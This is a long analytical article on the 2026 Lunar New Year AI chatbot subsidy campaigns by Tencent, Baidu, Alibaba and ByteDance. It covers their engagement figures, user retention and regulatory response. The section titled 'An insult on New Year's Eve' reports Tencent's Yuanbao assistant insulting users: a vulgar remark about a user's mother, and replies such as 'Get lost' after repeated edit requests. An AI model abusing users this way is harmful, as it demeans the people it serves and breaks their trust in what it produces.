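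Tencent kept developing Yuanbao Pai after the holiday. On 17 March, it let users add assistants built with OpenClaw to their groups. OpenClaw is an AI agent nicknamed "lobster" in China. According to DoNews, a desktop version of Yuanbao Pai with screen sharing followed on 25 March.

The Yuanbao Pai groups probably attracted far fewer people than the cash did during the giveaway. Tencent gave out surprise packets in the groups about 11 million times, so at most about 11 million people received one, a third of the number who received a shared packet. The groups could have had more users than that, because some members may never have received a surprise packet.

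### What do Tencent's figures show?

Tencent released one set of engagement figures less than a week into the giveaway and another at the end. Deep News reported both.

| What Tencent measured | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI image generation | up 30-fold since 1 February | 6 February |
| Average daily time per user | up more than 80% | 6 February |
| Exchanges between a new user and the assistant | more than eight rounds a day | 6 February |
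| AI tasks completed in the "Create" section | over 1 billion | 17 February |
| People who received a shared packet | over 34 million | 17 February |
| Active participants from third- and fourth-tier cities and below | 49% | 17 February |

The 30-fold rise is hard to interpret without a starting figure, because few people may have been using the image tool before. The app was also gaining users, which would have raised the total on its own. If the number of users had tripled, for instance, a 30-fold rise in total use would have been a tenfold rise per person.

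The time people spent claiming packets and reading the rules could explain the 80% increase in time per user, even though newcomers who only looked in briefly would have pulled the average down. Someone who had been spending five minutes a day in Yuanbao needed only four more to reach that increase, and the campaign alone could easily have taken up those four minutes.

New users' eight rounds a day may also have covered fewer than eight separate requests, since asking for a picture and then for four changes takes five rounds. Chatting with the AI was one way to earn a draw, so some people were probably just typing whatever would complete the task.

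At least 34 million people took part, so the billion tasks average out to at most about 29 per person over sixteen days, or fewer than two a day. One or two quick tasks a day is about what one would expect from people who were mainly interested in the draws. Deep News called the same billion both "tasks" and "creations", so it is unclear whether Tencent counted pictures that people rejected and asked the AI to redo.

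Some people probably enjoyed making the pictures. The differences between age groups suggest that people chose templates they liked. Someone who only wanted a draw might have tapped the first one on the screen. A count of the tasks people did without earning a draw would be much better evidence, but Deep News didn't report one.

Tencent's figure for smaller cities was 49% in Yuanbao, and the share in Yuanbao Pai was 47%. Chinese companies commonly sort cities into tiers by size and wealth, with Beijing and Shanghai in the first. The campaign reached well beyond the richest cities, which matters because an AI assistant needs ordinary users to become a mass product. 刺猬公社 cited reporting that older people and minors made up a notable part of Doubao's daily audience, so Doubao's success didn't depend only on office workers and technology enthusiasts either.

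People from third-tier cities and smaller places were still under-represented among the participants, since most of China's population lives there. Millions of people also travel from large cities to their home towns for Spring Festival. If Tencent sorted users by where their phones were, this travel would have raised the share from smaller places in February, even if the same people were using the app.

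The figure of 34 million recipients of shared packets is the most useful of these for judging the campaign's reach, because Tencent was counting people rather than actions. But a person could open Yuanbao and collect a friend's packet without asking the AI anything.

### The crash in the first days

Yuanbao crashed for a time on 2 February, the giveaway's second day, according to 刺猬公社. Tencent said a sudden surge in traffic had made some services briefly unstable, and the app recovered. The date is a little uncertain because 刺猬公社 also placed the crash shortly after the giveaway had fully started, which would fit 1 February at least as well.

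Tencent's explanation is plausible. Users rushed in at midnight for the new day's packets, and the campaign encouraged them to generate pictures, which takes far more computing power than drawing a random prize. Users completed an average of more than 700 AI tasks a second over the sixteen days, and the rate must have been higher at busy times.

Alibaba had similar trouble when the Qwen app's giveaway opened on 6 February. Chen (2026), in *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*, reported localised outages and quoted an official as saying that the company was "urgently adding resources". 刺猬公社 cited people familiar with earlier big holiday promotions at the video app Kuaishou and the social network Xiaohongshu, who said staff had regarded them as extreme stress tests of the companies' systems. Yuanbao had problems early in its giveaway but went on to handle billions of draws.

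### An insult on New Year's Eve

On 16 February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting picture with the message "Happy New Year, may your career be smooth". He didn't like the first results and asked for changes. After about five prompts, Yuanbao replaced the greeting with a vulgar insult about his mother, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). The man said he had used no forbidden words and hadn't hinted that he wanted an insult.

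Yuanbao's official account apologised in a comment under a post about the incident. It blamed an abnormal output in a conversation where the user had sent several messages, and said it had urgently corrected the problem. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) also reported the apology. The story spread in the media only on 25 February, so it probably deterred few people during the giveaway.

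Yuanbao had behaved this way before. Li (2026) reported in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* that a user who wanted help with a website's code had received the reply "Why are you so annoying?" Wallstreetcn quoted other replies from that episode, including "Get lost" and "Stop wasting others' time". According to DoNews, Tencent apologised then too, blamed an abnormal output, and said it had begun an investigation.

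In both cases, the user had repeatedly asked for changes. Tencent has described the kind of conversation in which the fault appeared, but not why the model became abusive. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so repeated complaints may have led the model to imitate an irritated person from its training data. Tencent has not confirmed this. Its work after the January complaint did not prevent a similar failure six weeks later.

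Such insults were probably very rare, since users completed more than a billion tasks and the Xi'an man's complaint is the only one in these reports from the giveaway period. Others may have received rude answers without complaining. But the failure affected one of the activities Tencent was promoting most heavily, and people who send New Year pictures to relatives or a boss need to be able to trust the words on them.

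### Could cash make up for a weak product?

Within the first three days of the giveaway, critics had raised the broader objection that Tencent was paying people to visit an app that gave them too little reason to stay. Ma Jinnan focused on Yuanbao Pai, which people opened with a single button at the bottom of the screen. It resembled a WeChat group but was stiff and confusing to use, and nothing in the app showed newcomers who came for the red packets what they could use the groups for.

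Ma's main argument was that it is harder for a group to switch apps than for one person. A discount can persuade someone to try another taxi or food-delivery app because that person can switch alone. A family chat can move only if the whole family agrees, and its members already have a group on WeChat. Cash may persuade them to try Yuanbao once, but they will probably return to WeChat to talk.

He also doubted that most groups needed an AI member. Friends chat to enjoy each other's company, and an assistant that keeps offering the best answer can spoil the mood. In work groups, he thought, automatic summaries and reminders could add to the message overload, and people could get the same help from a private chat with an AI. He underrated some uses. Someone returning to 200 unread messages may be glad of a summary, and a group watching basketball may enjoy asking an assistant questions, though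 neither use requires people to move their group to another app.

Ma therefore recommended building Tencent's AI into WeChat and its workplace version, WeCom, and developing an AI-centred phone. Tencent partly followed the first recommendation in May with WeChat's group-summary feature, which let people stay in their existing groups.

Sun (2026), in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway Can't Buy an AI*, thought the quality of the model mattered most. Red packets had solved a real problem in 2015 by getting people to link their bank cards, but they could not stop an AI from making things up. Sun imagined a user who wins 200 yuan, asks Yuanbao to write a complex program or analyse a 500-page business plan, and gets a poor answer. That user would keep the money and take the work to a better assistant. Sun expected users to leave the day the red packets ran out.

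Sun cited Internet Explorer, which lost to Google's faster Chrome despite being bundled with Microsoft Windows. By this reasoning, sending more people from WeChat to Yuanbao would only lead them to find its faults sooner. Yuanbao's history partly supports this, because its daily use had surged after Tencent added DeepSeek's popular model.

But the same episode weakens Sun's claim that Yuanbao was a generation behind DeepSeek, since Yuanbao's users had access to a DeepSeek model. Besides, many people want a picture, a recipe or a quick explanation, and may not notice which assistant is best at programming. Doubao's appeal to older and younger users suggests that an app can become very popular by being familiar and easy to use. Sun went too far in calling any spending that didn't make the model smarter a waste, and Tencent could easily afford to improve the model and spend on other things too.

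Tencent's own staff shared some of the critics' concerns. 刺猬公社 reported that the company had admitted in an internal review that it entered AI last and focused on product engineering without enough research into AI as a whole. The news outlet LatePost had reported that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told colleagues that their evaluation of Hunyuan had serious problems and urged them not to work only for high scores on public rankings. On 3 February, Yao said publicly that Tencent would think about how its models could give consumers more value.

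An unnamed person close to Tencent defended the campaign, telling Phoenix Tech, a Chinese news outlet quoted by 刺猬公社, that staff had discussed it over many rounds and agreed to look at the "long-term results". This conflicts with Ma's suspicion that a boss had demanded a big splash and nobody had dared to object. Figures from February could not show long-term results, but by November the results had disappointed Tencent's president, TechNode reported.

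## What did Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance offer over the same holiday?

Baidu gave cash to people who tried its AI effects and collected cards. Alibaba paid for milk tea and other goods that people ordered through its Qwen app. Its 3 billion yuan budget was three times Tencent's, and users could spend much of it only by asking the AI to place an order. ByteDance gave away cash, gadgets and the use of cars around the Spring Festival Gala.

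### Who started the race?

Caixin Global reported that Tencent and Baidu both announced their giveaways on Sunday, 25 January. Baidu began paying out the next day, six days before Tencent. 杨 wrote that Tencent moved first, but that can only refer to the announcement, which came at most a few hours before Baidu's.

ByteDance's holiday plans were under way before Tencent announced its giveaway. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, had secured the gala partnership in December, according to EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*. By 30 January, Alibaba had gathered Qwen staff from several cities on one campus to prepare its own red packets, Qingshan reported. Tencent was the first to announce a really large sum, twice Baidu's. Alibaba announced its 3 billion yuan on 2 February, the day after Yuanbao's draws opened.

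ByteDance was the last to announce a cash offer, on 10 February. It had not announced one by 2 February, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026).

| Company and app | Announced sum | Dates in 2026 | Action rewarded | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Wenxin | 500 million yuan | 26 January to 12 March | trying AI effects, collecting cards | Baidu's search app |
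| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 1 to 17 February | logging in, doing AI tasks, sharing packets | WeChat chats |
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 billion yuan | from 6 February, later extended to 28 February | updating the app, inviting friends, ordering through the AI | Alibaba's shopping and delivery services |
| ByteDance, Doubao | none announced | from 13 February, with the gala on 16 February | making greetings and portraits | the Spring Festival Gala |

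### Baidu's cards and AI effects

Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, which some English reports call Ernie, is built into the Baidu search app, so the app's users didn't need to install anything new. Qingshan put the app's audience at 700 million people a month. Baidu wanted people who came to search to start asking the assistant instead.

Baidu users earned red packets by playing through a story called "Fantastic Life", which had nearly 200 AI effects, 杨 reported. Baidu also ran four rounds of card collecting. The first 1,000 people to complete a set, including rare cards such as "Get Rich Right Away", could win 10,000 yuan each. The Chinese for "right away" also means "on horseback", which suited the Year of the Horse. If Baidu meant 1,000 winners over all four rounds, these prizes totalled 10 million yuan, or 2% of its budget. The 100 Xiaoma cards Tencent announced were worth 0.1% of its Yuanbao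 giveaway.

Collecting cards gave people a reason to come back, and Baidu kept the campaign going for more than three weeks after Lunar New Year's Day. But Baidu spread 500 million yuan, half of Tencent's total, over 46 days, which is about 11 million yuan a day compared with Tencent's 59 million. Baidu also put AI features into a smaller gala on Beijing's own TV station.

More than a million people took part on the first day, according to Qingshan. On 10 February, Baidu said that the assistant's monthly users had quadrupled since the promotion began (Caixin, *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War*, 2026). Use of its image tools had risen 50-fold and of its video tools 40-fold. The quadrupling is hard to reconcile with Qingshan's figure of over 200 million monthly Wenxin users in late January, since four times that would be over 800 million, more than the whole Baidu app had.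 Baidu was probably counting a narrower group, such as people who used particular features.

### Alibaba's free milk tea

Alibaba's "Spring Festival Treat Plan" was its largest Spring Festival campaign to date, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026). Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reported that from 6 February, anyone who updated the Qwen app or invited a new user got a 25-yuan milk-tea voucher, valid at more than 300,000 shops. People could also spend it on New Year goods at Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's fast-delivery service.

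To use the voucher, a person told Qwen what they wanted, and the app arranged the order. Alibaba had connected Qwen to its shopping, payment, travel and map services, so the user didn't have to open each one. An order took two or three turns of conversation, according to EHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026).

Users placed 5 million orders in the first five hours and more than 10 million in nine. Qwen's president, Wu Jia, said first-day orders were 15 times the forecast, which helps explain the outages that day. In Zhengzhou, delivery drivers lined up outside a milk-tea shop to collect orders.

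Alibaba also rewarded users for recruiting friends. Chen reported that users who brought in three friends in one day entered a draw for up to 10,000 yuan, although WeChat blocked the campaign's links. A second wave, from 13 February, gave each user a chance to win up to 2,888 yuan in cash.

Alibaba wanted people to get used to shopping through an AI. *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026), an article on Alibaba's own news site, called the result a "behavioral shift". Nearly half of the orders in the first six days came from counties and rural areas, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase.

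Those 120 million orders can't all have used a full voucher at Alibaba's expense. At 25 yuan each, they would have cost exactly 3 billion yuan, leaving nothing for the cash packets that began two days later. Some customers must have paid for part or all of their orders, or shops may have borne some of the cost.

By 23 February the total had reached nearly 200 million orders. EHangzhou's figures for milk tea, fruit tea and coffee add up to about 101 million cups, so drinks could account for up to half of the orders. People also bought more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs. Caixin reported that over 130 million people had used Qwen's shopping features by 17 February, or about one and a half orders per person at most, so many of them may have ordered only one free drink.

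Alibaba also reported that users activated the "Qwen help me" command more than 5 billion times by 17 February, or at least 25 times for every order placed over the whole holiday. If an order really took two or three turns, most of those commands led to no purchase. People may have been checking prices, retrying during the outages or playing with the app.

Film bookings through Qwen rose 372-fold on 15 and 16 February, but Alibaba had connected its ticketing service, Damai, to the app only that month, so the starting figure was probably tiny. The sevenfold rise in train, plane and other transport bookings is more informative, because letting an AI book a journey home takes more trust than letting it order a milk tea.

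### ByteDance and the Spring Festival Gala

ByteDance had access to the Spring Festival gala's television audience, as Tencent had in 2015. The gala reached 677 million viewers across all platforms by midnight on 16 February, according to China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026). ByteDance also had experience with the load such an event puts on servers. Volcano Engine handled 70.3 billion red-packet interactions on Douyin during the 2021 gala.

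ByteDance opened its giveaway three days before the broadcast. Users could win cash by making greetings or New Year portraits on a page in Doubao. Most reported getting between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, with 1.66 and 1.88 yuan common, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. People who won nothing may have been less likely to post about it.

ByteDance promised cash and more than 100,000 prizes for the gala itself. Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) reported that the prizes included Unitree robots and the use of an Audi or a Mercedes-Benz. Doubao's model supplied the robots' speech and the cars' assistants, so the prizes also showed what the model could do outside a phone.

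During the gala, Doubao also translated song lyrics as performers sang, gave viewers background information and produced visual effects for some of the acts, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). KrASIA's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* reported that the hosts repeatedly urged viewers to open the app and make a greeting or a profile picture.

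ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions that night, more than 100 million greetings and over 50 million pictures. In the busiest minute, when a host started a second round, its models processed 63.3 billion tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. Semafor's *AI promotions lure Chinese users* put that peak at about 47 billion English words.

The greetings and pictures are easier to interpret than the interactions. They make up only about 8% of the 1.9 billion, and ByteDance's reported figures don't define the rest, which may include taps to open a packet. Still, 150 million greetings and pictures in one evening is more than twice Yuanbao's daily average of about 63 million AI tasks. The comparison slightly favors Doubao because it uses a single peak night for Doubao and a sixteen-day average for Yuanbao.

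Doubao was already the most widely used assistant in China, so ByteDance had less need than its rivals to introduce its app. The gala gave existing users something new to do with Doubao and showed it to relatives who had never opened it, often with someone in the room who could help them use it.

### Paying people to open, share or buy

All four companies wanted their assistant to become the first AI that people open for everyday needs, which Asia Society, a US policy institute, called the "default AI entrance". They paid people to do different things, and so got different results.

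Rewarding people for opening an app is a simple way to get them to install it and look at it, but anyone can earn the reward in seconds without wanting the product. Tencent and ByteDance asked users for slightly more, a chat or a picture.

Rewards for sharing get users to do the advertising, as they did with Yuanbao's links, but can also attract organised profit-seekers. According to an article on TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, in December 2020 Google Pay offered $21 each to a user and the friend they invited. Chinese speakers in Silicon Valley began trading invitations in WeChat groups and paying kickbacks. In response, Google cut the number of invitations and required the friend to make a payment of at least $10 first.

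Paying people to buy something sets a similar condition, because the customer has to choose a product, give an address and trust the app to get the order right. Alibaba gave many of its vouchers to people who updated Qwen or invited friends, as Tencent gave draws for visits and shares. But Yuanbao's winners got cash, while a Qwen voucher was worth nothing until its owner placed an order.

This made Alibaba's design the closest of the four to WeChat's in 2015, when people learned to pay by sending money. It also suited Alibaba's business, which can earn money when someone orders groceries through Qwen. Tencent had no comparable income from a greeting picture.

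Still, a free purchase is weak evidence of a habit. TMTPost distinguished an action people can perform once for a reward from a behaviour that continues afterwards. It cited China's private pensions, where banks rewarded customers for opening accounts but only about 22% of account holders then paid money in. By that test, full-price orders through Qwen are the ones that matter, but Alibaba's holiday totals don't separate them from subsidised orders.

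### Did the companies give away 4.5 billion yuan?

The total usually reported for the holiday is 4.5 billion yuan. CGTN's *Billions in red packets* (2026) attributed it to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. But Alibaba had announced 3 billion yuan, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million, which add up to 4.5 billion without ByteDance's cash, robots and cars.

The total also leaves out smaller campaigns and ordinary advertising. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, paid cash to new users of its medical assistant, Afu. Caixin reported that Tencent was promoting Yuanbao in the countryside with loudspeaker trucks and slogans painted on walls. Much of Alibaba's share went on free orders, so "red packets" is not an accurate label for the whole sum. The total is best understood as what three companies pledged, and the four together probably spent more.

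A reposted English article gave a total of 80 billion yuan, which is far too high. Chinese counts large sums in *yi*, units of 100 million, and careless translation turns 30 *yi* (3 billion) into 30 billion. Deep News' *Doubao Enters Spring Festival AI Red Packet Competition* (2026) made this mistake with all three budgets, giving Alibaba 30 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and Baidu 5 billion. The 80 billion was probably 8 billion in the original. Even 8 billion would be 3.5 billion more than the announced sums, and no company's announcement explains the difference.

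### What did regulators say?

China's State Administration for Market Regulation called in seven internet platforms on Friday, 13 February, and told them to rein in aggressive promotions and cutthroat competition. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) lists the seven as Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, the delivery company Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. The regulator reminded them of the laws on pricing, unfair competition, consumer rights and online trade.

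The regulator's statement, as Cheng reported it, didn't mention AI or red packets. The law firm CMS, in *China regulatory update* (2026), thought the meeting may have been related to the AI giveaways. The timing and the presence of all four companies' businesses support this. But JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale had been fighting a subsidy war over food delivery since 2025, which would explain the list of companies equally well. The regulator may have had both in mind, since Qwen's vouchers paid for drinks on Taobao Flash Sale.

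Regulators also issued new compliance rules on exclusivity deals and selling below cost, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). Free milk tea is below cost, but Table.Media's *Subsidy battle* (2026) concluded on 16 February that Beijing was letting the companies carry on for now. Alibaba's cash packets and Doubao's giveaway had both started on the day of the meeting, and four days later Alibaba said it would extend its campaign.

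## Did Yuanbao close the gap with Doubao?

Yuanbao narrowed Doubao's lead in relative terms in February 2026, the month of the giveaway, but lost the ground again within weeks. By QuestMobile's estimates, Doubao had about eleven times as many daily users as Yuanbao in January, fewer than six times as many in February, and more than fifteen times as many after the holiday. The absolute gap grew even in February, when Yuanbao added 10 million daily users and Doubao added 21 million.

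### First place in the App Store

On 1 February, Yuanbao replaced Doubao as the top free app in Apple's Chinese store, a position Doubao had held for months. 刺猬公社 reported that Doubao was fifth by 4 February. The apps that had passed it included Ant Group's Afu and two other ByteDance apps, Douyin Selected and Soda Music.

A download chart ranks apps mainly by how many people have recently installed them. Opening Doubao ten times a day does nothing for its position. Someone who installs Yuanbao, collects 2 yuan and deletes it counts as much as someone who keeps it for years. Doubao's size was even a handicap, because many of the people who might want it already had it. Far fewer had Yuanbao, and they needed it to collect Tencent's cash. Doubao could therefore fall to fifth place while more people were using it than before.

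Yuanbao did not stay on top for long. Qwen reached first place after Alibaba began giving away milk tea on 6 February, according to 强调Next's *字节算力承压、腾讯两头下注* (2026), a commentary published on TMTPost. By March, the app-data firm Diandian was writing in *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) that Yuanbao had "briefly topped the charts". "Tofu buns" is a machine translation of Doubao, which means a bun filled with bean paste.

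### The peak on New Year's Eve

When the giveaway ended, Tencent announced that Yuanbao had more than 50 million daily users and 114 million monthly users, according to IT Home's *腾讯大幅削减元宝投入* (2026). The daily figure probably came from a single day. AICPB, a firm that tracks AI products, estimated that Yuanbao grew from 20 million daily users in early February to a peak of 50 million on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve, according to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU*.

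AICPB estimated that Doubao had more than 100 million users on the same day, when it was part of the Spring Festival Gala. So on its best day, when Tencent also released a hundred extra Xiaoma cards, Yuanbao had at most half as many users as Doubao.

Even that comparison may overstate Yuanbao's position relative to Doubao. Particle.news' *Doubao Tops 100 Million Holiday Users* reported that Doubao's total had roughly quadrupled since early February, so AICPB's figure for early February must have been only about 25 million. QuestMobile put Doubao at three times that in January, and people familiar with ByteDance's data put it above 100 million in December. If AICPB undercounted Doubao's users by that much at the start of February, it may have undercounted them on New Year's Eve too.

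QuestMobile's daily estimates are a better guide, because one firm counted all three apps before, during and after the campaign. *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a research note from the bank Nomura, gives the averages for February and the change since January. 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026) gives the levels the apps settled at after the holiday peak.

| Daily users, by QuestMobile's count | January 2026 | February 2026 | After the holiday |
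|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 7.0 million | 17.2 million | about 9 million |
| Doubao | 74.5 million | 95.8 million | about 140 million |
| Qwen | 5.7 million | 38 million | about 30 million |
| Doubao users per Yuanbao user | 10.6 | 5.6 | about 16 |

Yuanbao's February average, which is far below Tencent's 50 million, includes eleven days after the giveaway. If 9 million people a day opened Yuanbao on those days, it averaged about 22 million a day during the campaign. The New Year's Eve peak could have been more than twice that average because families were at home and the draw had new top prizes. Tencent may also have counted people whom QuestMobile missed.

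### After the money ran out

Yuanbao's monthly user count fell more slowly than its daily count because it included people who opened the app only once. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), an article in the Beijing News, cites an estimate from Xsignal, another measurement firm, of 79 million monthly users in June, nearly 40% below February. That implies about 130 million in February, more than Tencent reported. The monthly count had fallen for two months running and dropped below 100 million. If those months were May and June, Yuanbao still had more than 100 million monthly users in April, long after most of them had stopped opening it every day.

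Doubao, by contrast, had around 500 million monthly users from March onwards and a record 528 million in June, almost 60% more than in January, according to Xsignal.

QuestMobile's monthly totals are lower. For May, 强调Next reported separate figures for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek, and a combined total of more than 710 million for those three plus Yuanbao. Subtracting the three leaves Yuanbao with at least 53 million, and at most about 60 million if the combined total was below 720 million. The June figures come from 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026), which named only the top three AI apps.

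| Monthly users | QuestMobile, March | QuestMobile, May | QuestMobile, June | Xsignal, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 345 million | 368 million | 382 million | 528 million |
| Qwen | 166 million | 162 million | 167 million | over 200 million |
| DeepSeek | 127 million | 127 million | 130 million | 165 million |
| Yuanbao | outside the top three | roughly 53–60 million | outside the top three | 79 million |

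TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) mislabeled the June totals as May's. But it also reported that Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June, and adding those to May's 368 million gives a June total of 382 million.

Doubao had between six and seven times as many monthly users as Yuanbao in early summer, by either firm's count. In mid-December, the ratio was a little over seven in QuestMobile's weekly figures. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that Yuanbao's position relative to Doubao was about the same half a year later, despite the billion-yuan giveaway. 强调Next likewise concluded that Yuanbao's users had basically fallen back to their level before the holiday. The daily figures in the first table are consistent with a small gain, from 7 million to about 9 million.

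Doubao kept growing after June. 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026) reported that Doubao had 419 million users in September. By then, ByteDance's free short-drama app, Hongguo, had overtaken it with 430 million.

Publicity was a poor guide to these trends. Xsignal and the Beijing News also rank AI apps by media attention, and Yuanbao rose to third on that list during the holiday. Doubao led the list for nine months, then slipped to third in May and June, when its number of users reached a record.

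### Why do the totals disagree?

Outside firms can't see a company's servers, so they have to estimate how many people use its apps, and they differ in what they include. Xsignal's total for Doubao covers both the app and the website, according to 杜 and 罗. QuestMobile's ranking covers only stand-alone apps and leaves out the assistants that phone makers build in.

These choices can produce very different answers. Shi and Guo reported that daily users of Baidu's Ernie Bot rose by only 0.1 million in February, to 0.69 million. Baidu had announced that the assistant's monthly users had quadrupled, but a firm that counts only stand-alone apps would miss nearly everyone who used it inside Baidu's search app.

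Some published figures may also be mislabeled. Asia Society put Doubao's monthly users at about 163 million around the time the giveaways began, well below the 227 million that Caixin Global had reported for December. The 163 million figure may have been a weekly count, since it is close to QuestMobile's weekly figure of 155 million.

Xsignal's June totals are higher than QuestMobile's for every app in the table, by 38% for Doubao and 27% for DeepSeek. Comparing figures from different firms can therefore suggest a rise or fall that never happened. Comparing Tencent's 114 million in February with QuestMobile's estimate for May would make it look as if Yuanbao had lost about half its users. Xsignal's own figures show a loss of nearly 40% over a slightly longer period.

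A company's own count has a different weakness because the company chooses when to publish it. Tencent released Yuanbao's numbers the day after the giveaway ended, when they were probably as high as they would ever be.

### Qwen kept more of its new users

Qwen's rise was much steeper. QuestMobile reported that its daily users rose from 7.07 million to 73.52 million, then fell to about 40 million. 强调Next put the increase on the first day of the milk-tea offer alone at 51 million. AICPB's estimates were again far lower, at a peak of 30 million on New Year's Eve and 22 million by 21 February. However, AICPB also found that Qwen lost the smallest share of its users after the peak and Yuanbao the largest.

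Based on QuestMobile's February averages, Qwen's holiday gain was about 33 million daily users over January, and it kept about 24 million of them, or roughly three-quarters, once usage settled. Yuanbao gained 10 million and kept about 2 million, or a fifth. If the gain is measured at Qwen's peak instead, Qwen kept only about a third.

These aren't strictly retention rates, which measure the share of new users who still use an app after a given time and require following the same people. Yuanbao may have kept more than a fifth of its newcomers while losing some older users, or kept fewer and gained other users later. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the hope of Citi's analysts that a week or more of frequent use would make people depend on an assistant. If many newcomers had come to depend on Yuanbao, its daily total would have stayed well above January's.

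Xsignal's monthly figures for Qwen follow a similar path. Qwen had 72 million users in January, 322 million in February, and between 170 million and 190 million in the following months. In June it had more than 200 million again, so about half of the February gain remained.

强调Next attributed the difference to what the subsidies paid for. Alibaba's money went into a working system for ordering, payment and delivery, while Yuanbao's red packets were "more like a one-off game". AICPB also credited Qwen's practical uses. This is plausible, since someone who has ordered tea through Qwen has a saved delivery address and knows how to order again. But Alibaba also had a larger budget and continued its offer for eleven days after Tencent stopped, so some of the people who stayed with Qwen in late February were still receiving subsidies.

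### How often did people come back?

By September, the people still using Yuanbao opened it fairly regularly. National Business Daily, citing QuestMobile's autumn report, reported how often the average user of each app opened it that month.

| App | Uses per person, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao | 38.7 |
| Kimi | 26.2 |
| Qwen | under 20 |
| Wenxin | under 20 |

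Yuanbao's users opened it about 1.3 times a day on average, a little over half as often as Doubao's users (2.4) and at least twice as often as Qwen's. Qwen had kept far more people, but many apparently needed it only now and then, as one would expect of an app they had installed to order something. If Yuanbao still had about 55 million monthly users in September and Qwen still had 167 million, Yuanbao's users opened it about 2 billion times that month and Qwen's at most 3.3 billion, so Yuanbao was closer to Qwen in use than in number of users.

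Yuanbao was further behind Doubao. Doubao's 419 million users opened it 72 times each in September, or about 30 billion times in total, some fourteen times as often as Yuanbao on the same assumption. Doubao's more frequent use also explains why its lead is much larger in daily users than in monthly ones. 每日新闻摘录 reported that about a third of Doubao's monthly users opened it on an average day in the first quarter, a higher share than for Qwen or Yuanbao.

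Yuanbao's average of 38.7 uses per person doesn't prove that the giveaway created regular users, because an average also rises when occasional users leave. Suppose an app has 10 million regulars who open it 60 times a month and 40 million casual visitors who open it 5 times. The average is 16. If 30 million of the casual visitors leave, the average doubles to about 32, even though the regulars haven't changed their habits. Much of Yuanbao's use may come from people who already liked the app in January.

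Doubao's users also became slightly less active over the summer, opening the app 6.1% less often in September than in June and spending 7.8% less time in it. DeepSeek's users opened theirs 5.8% more often, and spent 137 minutes a month in it, compared with 133 for Doubao's users. QuestMobile concluded that the contest to become people's entry point to AI was nearly over and that companies were now competing over how often people used their apps.

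### Why was Doubao so far ahead?

Purchased display advertising does not explain Doubao's lead. 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*, reported that among the ten biggest AI advertisers in the first half of 2026, Qwen bought 35.9% of the display advertising and Yuanbao 32.8%, leaving 31.3% for the other eight. Doubao must therefore have bought less than Yuanbao, whether or not it was one of the eight. ByteDance could, however, promote Doubao on its own apps without buying advertising.

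Doubao's early start can't have been decisive, though it is often given as a reason for its lead. Doubao had already passed Baidu's Ernie Bot in popularity by the month Tencent launched Yuanbao, according to Zhang (2024), in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, so Baidu had lost its lead despite being ahead first. DeepSeek's history is stronger evidence. 强调Next reported that in May 2026 Doubao's monthly user total was up 182% on a year earlier and DeepSeek's was down 24%. Those figures imply that DeepSeek had about 167 million users in May 2025 and Doubao about 130 million. DeepSeek had become popular only that winter but was already ahead of Doubao, which won most of its lead over the following year.

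ByteDance's video apps are a stronger explanation. Asia Society wrote that Doubao's integration into Douyin had boosted its numbers. Sacra, which researches private companies, argued in *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win* that people came across Doubao where they were already watching and making short videos, so trying it took little effort. ByteDance has done this with other products. Shi and Guo attributed Soda Music's growth to referrals from Douyin and a push for AI remixes. The app's daily users rose 90% in a year to 50 million, almost level with Tencent's QQ Music.

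Reach alone can't explain why Doubao won, because Tencent had a larger channel than ByteDance. QuestMobile counted 1.154 billion monthly users for WeChat in June and 1.029 billion for Douyin. ByteDance could put Doubao in front of Douyin's viewers itself, whereas Yuanbao relied on users to post links, which WeChat soon blocked. In November 2026, Tencent said that Xiaowei, an assistant it was still testing with some WeChat users, had 30 million daily users, IT Home reported. That was more than half of Yuanbao's holiday peak, also by Tencent's count. Xiaowei was built into WeChat, so people didn't have to install anything to use it.

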